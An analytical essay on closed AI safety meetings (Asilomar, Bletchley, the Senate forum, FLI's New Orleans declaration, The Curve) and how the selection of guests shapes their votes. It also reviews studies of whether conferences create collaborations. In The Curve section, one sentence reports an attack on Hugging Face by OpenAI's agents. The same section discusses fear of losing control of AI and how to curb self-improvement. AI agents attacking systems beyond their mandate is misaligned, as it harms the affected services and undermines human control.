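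Two smaller biases can combine to produce a factor of nine. If organisers are three times as likely to invite a supporter as a sceptic, and an invited supporter is three times as likely to accept, then supporters are nine times as likely to attend. This doesn't require bad faith, because organisers invite people whose work they know, and people who find a subject silly rarely give up a weekend for it. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, response rates alone differed more than sixfold between groups, even though filling in a questionnaire takes much less effort than travelling to a conference.

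The general rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the number of supporters for each opponent:

odds in the room = odds in the community × k

If supporters are k times as likely to attend as opponents, dividing the odds of support in a vote at the meeting by k gives an estimate of the odds in the whole community. The table shows this calculation for two results.

| Value of k | Support in the community if 90% of the room agrees | Support in the community if 94% of the room agrees |
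|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 90% | 94% |
| 3 | 75% | 84% |
| 9 | 50% | 64% |
| 20 | 31% | 44% |

A reader who knows the vote but not k cannot tell whether most of the community agrees. FLI's account of the 2017 principles, which at least 90% of attendees supported, gives no way to estimate it. For outsiders to correct for selection, a statement would have to come with:

- the way the organisers chose their guests, the number they invited, and the number who declined;
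- the votes for and against each point, with abstentions and the wording of any versions that failed;
- the guests' answers to the same questions before they arrived;
- the answers of a random sample of the people for whom the statement claims to speak.

Asking guests for their views before the meeting would help show how much of their agreement came from the discussion and how much from the choice of guests. If 88% agreed on arrival and 90% on departure, the discussion had very little effect on the overall level of agreement. Surveying people who were not invited would be the most useful step, because it measures wider opinion directly and removes the need to correct for who was invited. The Chatham House Rule allows organizers to publish the totals from these surveys, since totals do not identify anyone.

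Defenders of closed meetings can reply that the invited experts were never meant to represent the public. The biologists at Asilomar in 1975 knew far better than the average voter which experiments might let a dangerous organism escape. This is a good reply for questions of fact, provided the experts publish their reasons so that other experts can check them. But it is weak for questions about what AI should be for or how much risk is acceptable, because machine learning researchers have no special authority on those. Many statements from AI safety meetings mix the two kinds of question.

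### Missing guests at Asilomar and Bletchley

The complaint that closed meetings leave people out is older than AI safety. Berg invited almost only scientists to Asilomar, and critics objected that the wider public had no part in decisions about risks it might share. People living near a laboratory, for example, would have had an interest in whether an experiment there required air locks or only a lab coat. The argument that closed meetings offer speed and expertise is most persuasive in this case, because NIH could use the participants' text immediately. But excluding the public only delayed its involvement, since members of Congress and some states and towns soon took up the subject.

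On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, more than 100 organisations and individuals published a letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, criticising it. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, names three coordinators: Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI; the Trades Union Congress (TUC); and the Open Rights Group, which defends privacy and free expression online. The signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the AFL-CIO, an American union federation. Neil Lawrence, the machine learning researcher who had written about the 2015 NIPS symposium, also signed, so the critics were not all outsiders to the field.

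The letter's signatories called the summit "a closed door event" that concentrated on remote existential risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". Their examples of present harms were losing a job because of an algorithm, being treated unfairly on a loan because of a postcode, and biometric surveillance. They argued that dealing with these harms would lay the foundations for managing later ones, and asked for the people most exposed to AI to have "a powerful say and equal seat at the table". Kate Bell of the TUC said it "shouldn't just be tech bros and politicians" who shaped the future of AI.

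Sunak had explained the summit's focus four days earlier, in a speech at the Royal Society. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*, he said that people need not lose sleep over existential risks yet, but that the consequences would be incredibly serious if they materialised. He also pointed out that only the companies developing the technology were testing its safety. This is the best argument for the guest list, because the government wanted outsiders to test unreleased models, and only the developers, not trade unions, could agree to that.

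It does not explain why a meeting of about 150 people had so little room for anyone else. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit summary of pre summit engagement* described "a broad and inclusive dialogue" that welcomed civil society. The government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), gives that claim some support. The version dated 31 October includes the Algorithmic Justice League, the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI. AI Now had also signed the letter. The signatories' complaint that civil society's involvement was "selective and limited" was therefore more accurate than the talk of exclusion from some of their supporters.

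On the first day of the summit, several of these guests published their own statement. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Post-Summit civil society communique* (2023) urged governments to prioritize regulating well-established harms instead of concentrating narrowly on frontier models. Critics outside the summit were asking for much the same. The guests' presence had some effect, since the chair's summary recorded similar concerns. But the government had fixed the summit's five objectives before they arrived, and only governments and companies were parties to the testing agreement. Afterwards the government told UK Parliament that "an unprecedented range of attendees" had agreed the summit's measures, but this reveals little about how much influence each attendee had.

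### The Senate forum of September 2023

Seven weeks before Bletchley, the US Senate held its own closed meeting. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, invited Bill Gates, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and other executives to advise senators on AI legislation for three hours on 13 September. Confino (2023), in *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy*, reports objections from both parties. Josh Hawley, a Republican, called the forum "the biggest gathering of monopolists since the Gilded Age" and thought it wrong to treat such companies as a source of wisdom on their own regulation. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked why the organisers had barred the press and complained that the senators were asking no questions.

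Hawley's suspicion had some basis, since Confino found that the executives' recommendations largely matched their companies' interests. Zuckerberg, for example, praised open-source AI two months after his company, Meta, made its Llama 2 model free to the public. But a self-serving recommendation can still be correct. Senators who already knew what Meta sold could allow for the bias, though this is harder to do when the public cannot hear the argument.

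Schumer replied that senators needed to hear from experts in a highly technical field, and compared the process to the one behind the CHIPS and Science Act, which funded American semiconductor manufacturing. His reply addressed Hawley's objection better than Warren's, because expertise is a reason to invite Altman but not to keep voters from watching him. At least one guest could discuss the subject in public, since Altman had testified publicly that May and called regulation "essential".

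A public hearing would also have produced a transcript. If an executive promised the Senate in September that her company would never release a certain kind of model, and the company released one the following year, a senator could quote her promise. After a closed forum, the company can dispute what she said. Some executives spoke to reporters afterward, but each could choose what to repeat.

Candour would have been a stronger argument for closing Schumer's forum than expertise. An executive might admit in private that her company did not know how to control its next model, but avoid the subject in a hearing that shareholders and competitors could watch. If Warren was right that senators asked no questions, though, the forum was badly designed to get such admissions, because executives would have had to volunteer them in front of several competitors.

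### New Orleans, January 2026

From 26 to 28 January 2026, FLI held a conference in New Orleans for political, religious, labour and community leaders. Nguyen, a reporter at The Verge, writes that about 90 people attended and that they did not know who else was coming until they walked into the room. By her account, union representatives met conservative academics there, and progressives who had urged Bernie Sanders to run for president met supporters of Donald Trump.

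FLI published the result, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, in March 2026. Its 33 principles would prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and broad scientific consensus that it is safe. They would also deny AI systems legal personhood, require labels on AI-generated content that people could mistake for human work, and introduce criminal penalties for executives responsible for catastrophic harm.

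FLI deliberately kept the AI industry out. Javorsky told Nguyen that corporate interests had come to dominate other conferences "just by nature of their size and weight and funding capabilities". The event's web page, the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), does list the chief executives of two small AI companies, but no one who works for a leading developer. Leaving out the leading developers removed the conflict of interest that had troubled Hawley and the Bletchley protesters.

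Nguyen described the guest list as private, but the event page has short biographies of at least 100 people. Twelve of them worked for FLI and six for the company that helped run the event. About two dozen came from groups concerned mainly with the risks of AI. Most of the others came from unions, religious bodies, charities, think tanks, and campaigns by parents and young people. They were mostly American, so the meeting did little for people elsewhere, but it heard from many of the groups that Bletchley's critics had said were missing.

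The AFL-CIO signed the 2023 letter against Bletchley, but in 2026 its Tech Institute was on the guest list for New Orleans and endorsed the declaration. In a published statement, the institute supported the "spirit" of the principles but insisted that workers must help decide when and how employers use AI, and rejected the idea that AI adoption is inevitable. Another signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, noted that some provisions on liability and competition would need more work. Outsiders can learn much more from reservations like these than from a count of votes, because they show what each signatory did and did not accept.

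### Checking the 94%

Nguyen reports that 94% of attendees approved even the least popular position in the declaration. She does not identify the position, give a source for the figure, or say how many people voted. FLI's press release, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), says only that the coalition met in New Orleans to ratify a text written at several earlier workshops. Outsiders cannot confirm the figure from these documents, though it may well be right.

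If 90 people voted, 94% would mean about five objections. FLI's staff and allies could have inflated that result only slightly. Even if all twelve FLI employees and another 24 people from AI-risk groups voted in favour, so did 49 of the other 54 voters, or 91%.

The guests were still a selected group. Nguyen writes that the invited organisations were all fed up with technology companies that ignored their concerns. The meeting was striking because FLI had chosen people who disagreed about nearly everything else, but their political variety did not make them a representative sample on the question they were voting on. The views of a conservative broadcaster and a teachers' union leader who both already distrust AI companies are weak evidence of what people without that distrust think.

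The Future of Life Institute (FLI) then followed Javorsky's recommendation to ask people who had not attended. *New Poll* (2026) reports FLI's survey of 1,004 likely American voters, conducted on 19 and 20 February. In it, 69% agreed with the ban on superintelligence and 9% disagreed. Given two general visions of AI, 80% preferred the one with humans in charge and strong limits, as did 89% of Kamala Harris's voters and 73% of Trump's.

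Comparing the New Orleans result with the poll gives a rough value for k. If 69% of the public supported the position that won 94% in New Orleans, selection alone could explain the difference, without any persuasion, if supporters were about seven times as likely as everyone else to be in the room. If the comparison leaves out the 22% of voters who neither agreed nor disagreed, k falls to about two. In both cases, a majority of voters supported the position, which nobody could have inferred from the 94% alone.

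The poll has weaknesses too. The vision that won 80% support included protecting children, strong privacy rights and making companies accountable for harms, while the alternative offered fast progress, few rules and letting markets decide. Few people would choose a future in which children were less safe, and the question mentioned no costs. In another item, 77% agreed that companies must not be allowed to exploit children. If a statement that hardly anyone would openly oppose gets 77%, then 69% for a ban on superintelligence could mean that the ban is very popular or that people tend to agree with whatever sounds protective. A survey would be more convincing if it were run by an organisation with no interest in the result and asked what voters would give up for such a ban.

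### Who held the pen, and who heard the argument

FLI had a great deal of control over the meeting, so keeping companies out did not put the guests on equal terms. *Keep the Future Human*, an account by Richardson, the communications director of the G20 Interfaith Forum, describes how FLI's Anthony Aguirre opened the conference. He told participants that the goal was to produce a declaration by the end, and called the industry's attempt to build systems that replace people a "race to replace". FLI wrote the preamble, which uses the same phrase. The principles also reuse wording from the Asilomar list and from FLI's 2025 statement on superintelligence. The guests may have agreed wholeheartedly, but FLI had decided some of the declaration's content before inviting them.

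FLI sells no AI products and was not drafting rules for itself, so its influence was less troubling than a company's would have been. But it still had a campaign to run, with up to $8 million planned for advertising in five states, according to Hardin's press release. The declaration gave that campaign a list of well-known supporters.

The secrecy in New Orleans had a better justification than the Senate's. Political rivals may well need privacy to find out what they have in common, because a guest whose followers regard the other side as enemies could lose their trust by being seen in negotiations, even if the negotiations fail. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for the programme of Trump's one-time strategist Steve Bannon, told Nguyen that he was surprised by how quickly people agreed. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, who helped with the drafting but could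 not attend, described the result as an alliance of political opponents.

The text the signatories endorsed is public, so their members can hold them to it. By FLI's count, 908 people and 313 organisations have signed, although the list of organisations repeats several names and includes a few that seem to be individuals. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, also signed, so excluding executives from the meeting did not stop one of them from supporting its conclusions.

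However, Richardson's summary covers sessions on wealth, dignity and privacy without reporting a single disagreement, and nobody has said which principle the dissenters opposed or why. The New Orleans meeting answered the complaint about companies and, for Americans at least, much of the complaint about missing voices. The poll answered part of the statistical complaint. But FLI kept the arguments secret, as it had in 2015 and 2017, even though it could have published the objections without naming anyone.

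### The Curve, October 2026

Excluding companies also meant that few of the people who would have to follow the principles were there to test them. The Curve, a conference that the Golden Gate Institute for AI has held in Berkeley every year since 2024, takes the opposite approach. In *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, a guest post on the organisers' site, Pariser (2026) describes a few hundred laboratory executives, researchers, activists, funders, politicians and journalists. Tomicah Tillemann, who heads the Project Liberty Institute, also attended from the New Orleans coalition.

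One of the declaration's principles is that developers must not design systems that can improve themselves autonomously. Participants at The Curve, in Berkeley, discussed how to stop such self-improvement but found no obvious place to draw the line, because AI already writes code, monitors experiments and sometimes conceives them. One panelist suggested allowing a laboratory to use a model for its own research only after the model had been public for several months. An inspector could check compliance, and the delay would slow the cycle in which each model helps to build the next. This proposal is more useful to a legislator than a general prohibition, although the participants did not try to agree on it.

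The first Curve conference, in 2024, brought together people who worried about AI and people who wanted it to advance as fast as possible. The blogger Zvi writes that by the third, people in Washington and San Francisco took AI so seriously that the whole conference adopted the Chatham House Rule by default. Speakers could still agree to be named. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, gave an on-the-record talk about how soon superintelligence might arrive, and Pariser offered to credit anyone else who asked.

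The rule allowed some remarkable statements to be reported outside the meeting. A leader at one AI laboratory said that the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had substantially increased his fear of losing control. After hearing a rival's plan for alignment, an employee of another major laboratory told Pariser that it was basically the same as his own company's. He said that all of them had a plan for the next 14 months, but "nobody has a reasonable plan after that".

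That remark shows the value of candour, since a company would probably not approve it for a press release. It also shows the drawback, because readers cannot tell which company the speaker works for, whether his job gives him a view of its plans, or whether his managers would agree. A legislator could not summon him, and a journalist could not ask his employer to respond. The claim reached the public only as hearsay, though if true it is among the most important made at any conference that year.

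The Chatham House Rule protects speakers from being quoted, but it does not release them from promises to keep their employers' secrets. Zvi skipped the forecasting sessions, partly because people who knew more than he did about what was coming could not share it.

The Curve avoids the problem of the misleading vote by issuing no statement, but its informal polls illustrate how who attends can affect the results. In 2025 attendees placed pins on a scale to show how big a deal they thought AI would be, and nearly all of them chose 10. In 2026 more people chose 8 or 9, and the average fell by about 0.23 points. Zvi thought attendees were in denial, but he also noticed that more senior guests tended to follow AI less closely. The conference had drawn in more of these guests, so the average could have fallen even if no one had changed their mind.

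The mix of guests in Berkeley raises a less visible version of Hawley's concern. When an executive persuades a member of Congress over coffee that a bill is unworkable, the member may repeat the argument in Washington but may not say who made it. Voters would then have no way to take the company's interest into account, as they could when Zuckerberg praised open source.

The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference compromised by admitting journalists but making them hold their stories until the meeting ended. The scientists still argued about the dangers of one another's experiments, although they had as much reason to worry about press coverage of their work as an AI lab employee does in 2026.

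## What studies of other fields show about the effects of conferences

Organisers of both open and closed meetings say that attendees leave with collaborators they would not otherwise have found. In AI safety, the main evidence for this comes from surveys like EA Global's, which ask attendees what they think the event changed for them. Researchers have found better tests in political science, medicine and the natural sciences, where a hurricane, a random draw or software determined who met whom.

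### Why attendance says little by itself

People who attend the same conference often share a subject and know the same people, so they might have worked together anyway. Ambitious researchers may attend more conferences and also look harder for co-authors. Sometimes two people who have already agreed to work together sign up for a conference to talk in person.

*Comments are welcome* (2020), a study of economics, found a link between presenting a paper at conferences and publishing it well, but the link was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for how many colleagues had commented on the paper and how many seminars it had been presented at. Ambition may also lead researchers to present more and publish better, but it is harder to adjust for because it can't be counted like comments and seminars. A study would be more convincing if something other than the participants' own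 choices determined who met.

### The meeting that a hurricane stopped

The American Political Science Association cancelled its 2012 annual meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before it was due to open on 30 August, because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. The programme was already public, so Campos, Leon and McQuillin (2018), in *Lost in the Storm*, could identify thousands of people who had planned to attend.

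They compared the 2012 programme with those of the three previous years. They used the annual meeting of the Midwest Political Science Association as a second comparison, since it takes place in April and had finished before the storm. Their data cover 17,467 academics. They searched for joint working papers from one to three years after each meeting, and for joint journal articles over a slightly later period. They excluded pairs who had already written a paper together for the meeting.

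Economists call this method difference-in-differences. To take an invented example, suppose that 17% of the people at the American association's earlier meetings later wrote with another participant, but only 14% of those on the 2012 programme did. The cancellation might explain the three-point drop, but so might anything else that made political scientists collaborate less. Now suppose that the Midwest meeting's figure fell from 14% to 13% over the same years. One point of the American association's drop was then probably common to the whole field, and the remaining two points are the estimated effect of the cancellation.

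This reasoning fails if the two meetings would have diverged without the storm. A boycott could have caused that, since 1,109 academics had signed a petition against meeting in Louisiana, which did not recognise same-sex marriages. Campos and colleagues found no sign that the petitioners had gone to the Midwest meeting instead. The participants' publication records and other characteristics also followed similar trends at both meetings.

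Across all the meetings, about 16% of participants later wrote with another participant. The cancellation reduced that share by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16% of its usual level. This estimate is fairly imprecise, as its standard error is consistent with a fall of about 4% to 26%. Collaborations between people at different institutions fell, but there was no clear change among colleagues in the same department, who could already meet at work.

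The absolute numbers are small. Only about 6 in every 100,000 possible pairs at the 2009 meeting went on to collaborate, and a simple version of the calculation suggests that 76 fewer pairs collaborated because of the cancellation. The cancellation had no detectable effect on how many papers people published. Those who missed the meeting seem to have found other co-authors, more often from their existing circles. When two people who would have attended the cancelled meeting did publish together, their work appeared in journals ranked about five places lower on average. Campos and colleagues think conferences help mainly by matching co-authors better. They also tested whether meeting face to face at the conference helps co-authors improve a paper, and found no evidence that it does.

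The storm also stopped the job interviews normally held alongside the meeting. Their loss probably does not explain the missing collaborations, however, because the share of candidates who found academic posts that year was no different from the years before and after.

*The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact* (de Leon and McQuillin, 2020), by two of the same researchers, tracked the downloads and citations of 29,142 papers from the two series and found that the conference made papers more visible. Holding the meeting raised a paper's chance of being cited by about three percentage points within two years and five points within four, a relative increase of about 40% in both cases. These figures imply that roughly one paper in eight would have been cited within four years without the conference.

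The evidence was clearest for authors with little or moderate experience. Their papers seem to have gained because presenting the work and hearing reactions helped the authors improve or finish it. Well-established authors instead gained citations from people in the same session. The study may understate both effects, because the association posted printed programmes to everyone after the cancellation and most authors had presumably prepared their talks by then.

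### Random rooms and assigned conversations

An experiment at Harvard Medical School isolated the effect of one part of a conference, time in the same room, which the hurricane could not do because it removed the whole conference. In early 2012 the school offered up to $800,000 in grants for medical imaging research and required prospective applicants to attend one of three identical evening events. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017), in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, randomly assigned the 402 participants to rooms of roughly 30 to 40 people. For 45 minutes, half of the people in each room stood beside posters of their ideas while the others walked around, and then they swapped.

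Among pairs who came on the same night, 19 of the 6,702 who shared a room later applied for a grant together (0.28%), compared with 33 of the 19,962 who sat in different rooms (about 0.16%). The rate was therefore about 75% higher after 90 minutes of contact. But about 11 of the pairs who shared a room would have applied together even if sharing a room had made no difference, so the result depends on about eight extra applications. In the simplest version of the analysis, the difference narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

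The experiment also had no comparison group that did not meet. People in different rooms heard the same introduction, shared a refreshment break, and later received a booklet with everyone's posters and contact details. Even so, 148 of the 224 applications named only one attendee, because most applicants preferred to work with someone who had not come.

The Scialog conferences push participants much harder to collaborate. The Research Corporation for Science Advancement, a private funder, brings together about 50 early-career scientists and 10 senior ones for three days and uses software to assign them to discussion groups. At the end, they form teams of two to four and submit proposals, and the funder pays for some of them. *Catalyzing collaborations* (Zajdela, Huynh and colleagues, 2021) studied 254 participants at four of these conferences. Among people who had not known each other before,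 being in the same small group of three or four made teaming up 8.7 times as likely.

The software tried to mix disciplines and separate people who already knew each other, so the group assignments were not random. To check whether this explained the result, Zajdela and colleagues generated 2,500 other schedules that the organisers of one conference could just as well have used. If conversations had no effect on who teamed up, the eventual teammates should have had about as much time together under these schedules as under the real one. They had less under more than 99% of them. This is good evidence that the assigned conversations caused some of the teams to form.

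The study is weaker evidence that the conferences led to good research. The teams formed within three days, in a setting designed to produce teams, and the study counted proposals, not research results. Time spent together had no significant effect on whether people's proposals won funding.

*Higher-order interactions at scientific conferences influence team formation* (Zajdela and Landry, 2026) examines teams of three at the same conferences. Of nearly 114,000 possible trios, only 52 formed teams. The odds of forming a team were 22 times higher when all three people had talked together for half an hour, and 2.4 times higher when only two of them had a comparable amount of contact. Zajdela and Landry say that these figures are not causal evidence, but they suggest that organisers who want teams of three should bring all three people into one conversation rather than rely on a chain of introductions.

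### Who gains from a meeting

Participants at the Harvard events also wore electronic badges, which recorded when two people stood face to face within about a metre. *Engineering serendipity* (Lane, Ganguli and colleagues, 2020) combined the badge data with six years of publications. About a quarter of the badges failed, which left 306 scientists and 15,817 pairs.

Although sharing a room led to extra grant applications in 2012, it had no detectable effect, on average, on how many papers two people later wrote together. The effect may have depended on how much their fields overlapped. Lane and colleagues estimate that a conversation led to about 1.2 more joint papers when two people's medical fields partly overlapped, as when one worked on neurology and the other on both neurology and hormones. They estimate that it led to about one fewer joint paper when the fields were identical.

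The result for partial overlap is uncertain. Only about 300 pairs (1.9%) were in that group, and the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from slightly below zero to about 2.6 papers. *Engineering Serendipity* (Lane, Ganguli and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the study, reported that similarity had no direct effect on "knowledge creation", the published study's term for joint papers. The finding may therefore depend on how the researchers analysed the data.

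Meeting also seems to have made people in the same field less likely to cite each other. Lane and colleagues suggest that scientists who discover a close competitor may not want to draw attention to the competitor's work. Their main estimate is that a conversation reduced citations between two people in the same field by about three. This cannot be literally true, because pairs who had not talked averaged fewer than one citation. The simpler comparison between rooms gives a more believable reduction of about 0.4 citations per pair.

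Shared interests helped people collaborate in the short term. Of the 19 pairs who shared a room at Harvard and applied together, 11 worked in the same clinical area, compared with 9 of the 33 pairs from different rooms. In political science, the annual meeting roughly doubled a participant's chance of later writing with someone from the same broad programme theme, but had no clear effect on writing with people from other themes. Large conferences may therefore be better at helping specialists find each other than at connecting people from distant subjects.

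Newcomers have the most to gain from new contacts, and they seem to act on this. *Building connections* (2019), a study of who meets whom at conferences, found that younger scholars built contacts more actively than established ones. This fits the citation results from political science, where the benefit was clearest for less experienced authors.

### What the rates imply for a meeting of 80 people

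A meeting of 80 people contains 80 × 79 / 2 = 3,160 possible pairs. The table applies these percentages from each study to show how many of those pairs would collaborate.

| Rate used | Share of pairs | What counts as collaboration | Expected among 80 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political science meeting, 2009 | 0.006% | A joint paper in the following years | About 0.2 pairs |
| Harvard, different rooms | 0.16% | A joint grant application within about five weeks | About 5 pairs |
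| Harvard, same room | 0.28% | A joint grant application within about five weeks | About 9 pairs |
| Scialog | 3.5% to 6.3% | A joint proposal at the end of the conference | 111 to 199 pairs |

Based on the Harvard study's figures, the meeting would increase the number of joint projects from about five to nine. The study's standard error is large enough that the true gain could be anywhere from zero to about eight.

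The figure of five is not quite what to expect without a meeting, because even the Harvard pairs in different rooms had attended the same event. The figure of nine may be too high for a group this large, because the Harvard rooms held at most 43 people and nobody can have a proper conversation with each of 79 others in 90 minutes.

The wide range in the table reflects participants' different reasons for attending. Scialog's guests came to form teams, and Harvard's applicants needed at least one partner to qualify for a grant. Political scientists at a meeting of several thousand people had neither incentive. An AI safety conference that offers no money and sets no deadline might produce joint projects at a far lower rate than Harvard's.

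The 2015 Puerto Rico conference was almost exactly this size, with 77 listed participants, but several of them had worked together before. People who already know each other are more likely to collaborate even without a conference, so the meeting adds less. Employees of competing companies may want to work together but find that their employers will not let them publish the results.

Other differences suggest that AI safety meetings may have larger effects. The Harvard scientists all belonged to one university system, and many worked on the same campus, so they could have found each other without the event. An AI safety meeting can introduce a student in Singapore to a researcher in London, and the political science study found that the cancellation hurt collaborations across institutions most.

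### Distance, travel and online meetings

If conferences help mainly by overcoming distance, cheaper travel should have a similar effect. Campos and colleagues cite research by Catalini and others, which found that falling air fares led to more scientific collaboration. They also cite studies finding that Bitnet, an early computer network, greatly increased joint work between universities. So people can collaborate more without attending a conference when it becomes easier to visit or write to each other.

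Boudreau and colleagues suggest that scientists may be able to work together remotely but still need to meet in person to choose a collaborator. A 2015 survey cited by Zajdela and Landry found that one in six collaborators who worked in different places had met at a conference.

The pandemic moved many conferences online, which gave researchers a chance to compare how many collaborations online and in-person conferences produce. However, *Virtual academic conferencing* (2024), a review of research published from 1984 to 2021, found that the literature was mainly descriptive, listing the advantages and disadvantages of online conferences rather than measuring the collaborations they produced.

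### Collaboration and research direction

Nearly all of this research is about who works with whom. The larger claims about AI safety meetings are about what people work on, such as the claim that a conference persuaded machine learning researchers to take up safety. Either effect can occur without the other. Two people may meet at a conference and write a paper that each would otherwise have written with someone else, which leaves the field's direction unchanged. A researcher may also hear a talk and then spend ten years working alone on a new problem, in which case a study of co-authorship would record no effect.

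Researchers have concentrated on co-authorship partly because it is easy to measure. Databases list who wrote each paper, but someone has to judge whether a paper represents a change of subject.

The follow-up of the Harvard events is a rare attempt to do this. Lane and colleagues used the standard subject headings that librarians and software attach to medical papers. For each pair of scientists, they counted how often one scientist's later papers carried headings that had previously appeared only on the other's. Across all pairs, sharing a room made no clear difference. But among pairs with a moderate number of shared interests, the share of headings that passed between them was 7.7% for those who had talked and 4.1% for those who had not. The difference is about six headings per scientist, roughly the number attached to a single paper, so a scientist could add that many by using a new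 technique once.

Lane and colleagues also report that 21% of pairs who had shared a room published in journals about advanced imaging, compared with 6% of other pairs. A note to the study gives totals of 48 journals for the first group and 169 for the second. If the percentages are shares of those journals, each group published in about ten imaging journals, and the difference is much weaker evidence of a change in research direction.

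Even a firm result would apply only to people who had already chosen to attend an event about imaging and seek funding to study it. It would be weak evidence about whether a meeting can persuade researchers who doubt a subject is worth their time, as many machine learning researchers doubted AI safety was in 2015.

Organisers could test this by allocating some invitations at random. Researchers have already randomised places at smaller events. De Leon and McQuillin cite a trial in which a mentoring workshop for female assistant professors affected their later publications and grant applications. *A randomized controlled trial of a team science intervention* describes two five-day "Innovation Labs", held in 2017 and 2018, at which early-career medical researchers formed teams across disciplines. If an AI safety conference had more good applicants than places, its organisers could allocate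 the last 40 places by lottery and compare what the winners and losers were working on two years later. A trial this small would detect only a large effect, but organisers usually claim large effects.
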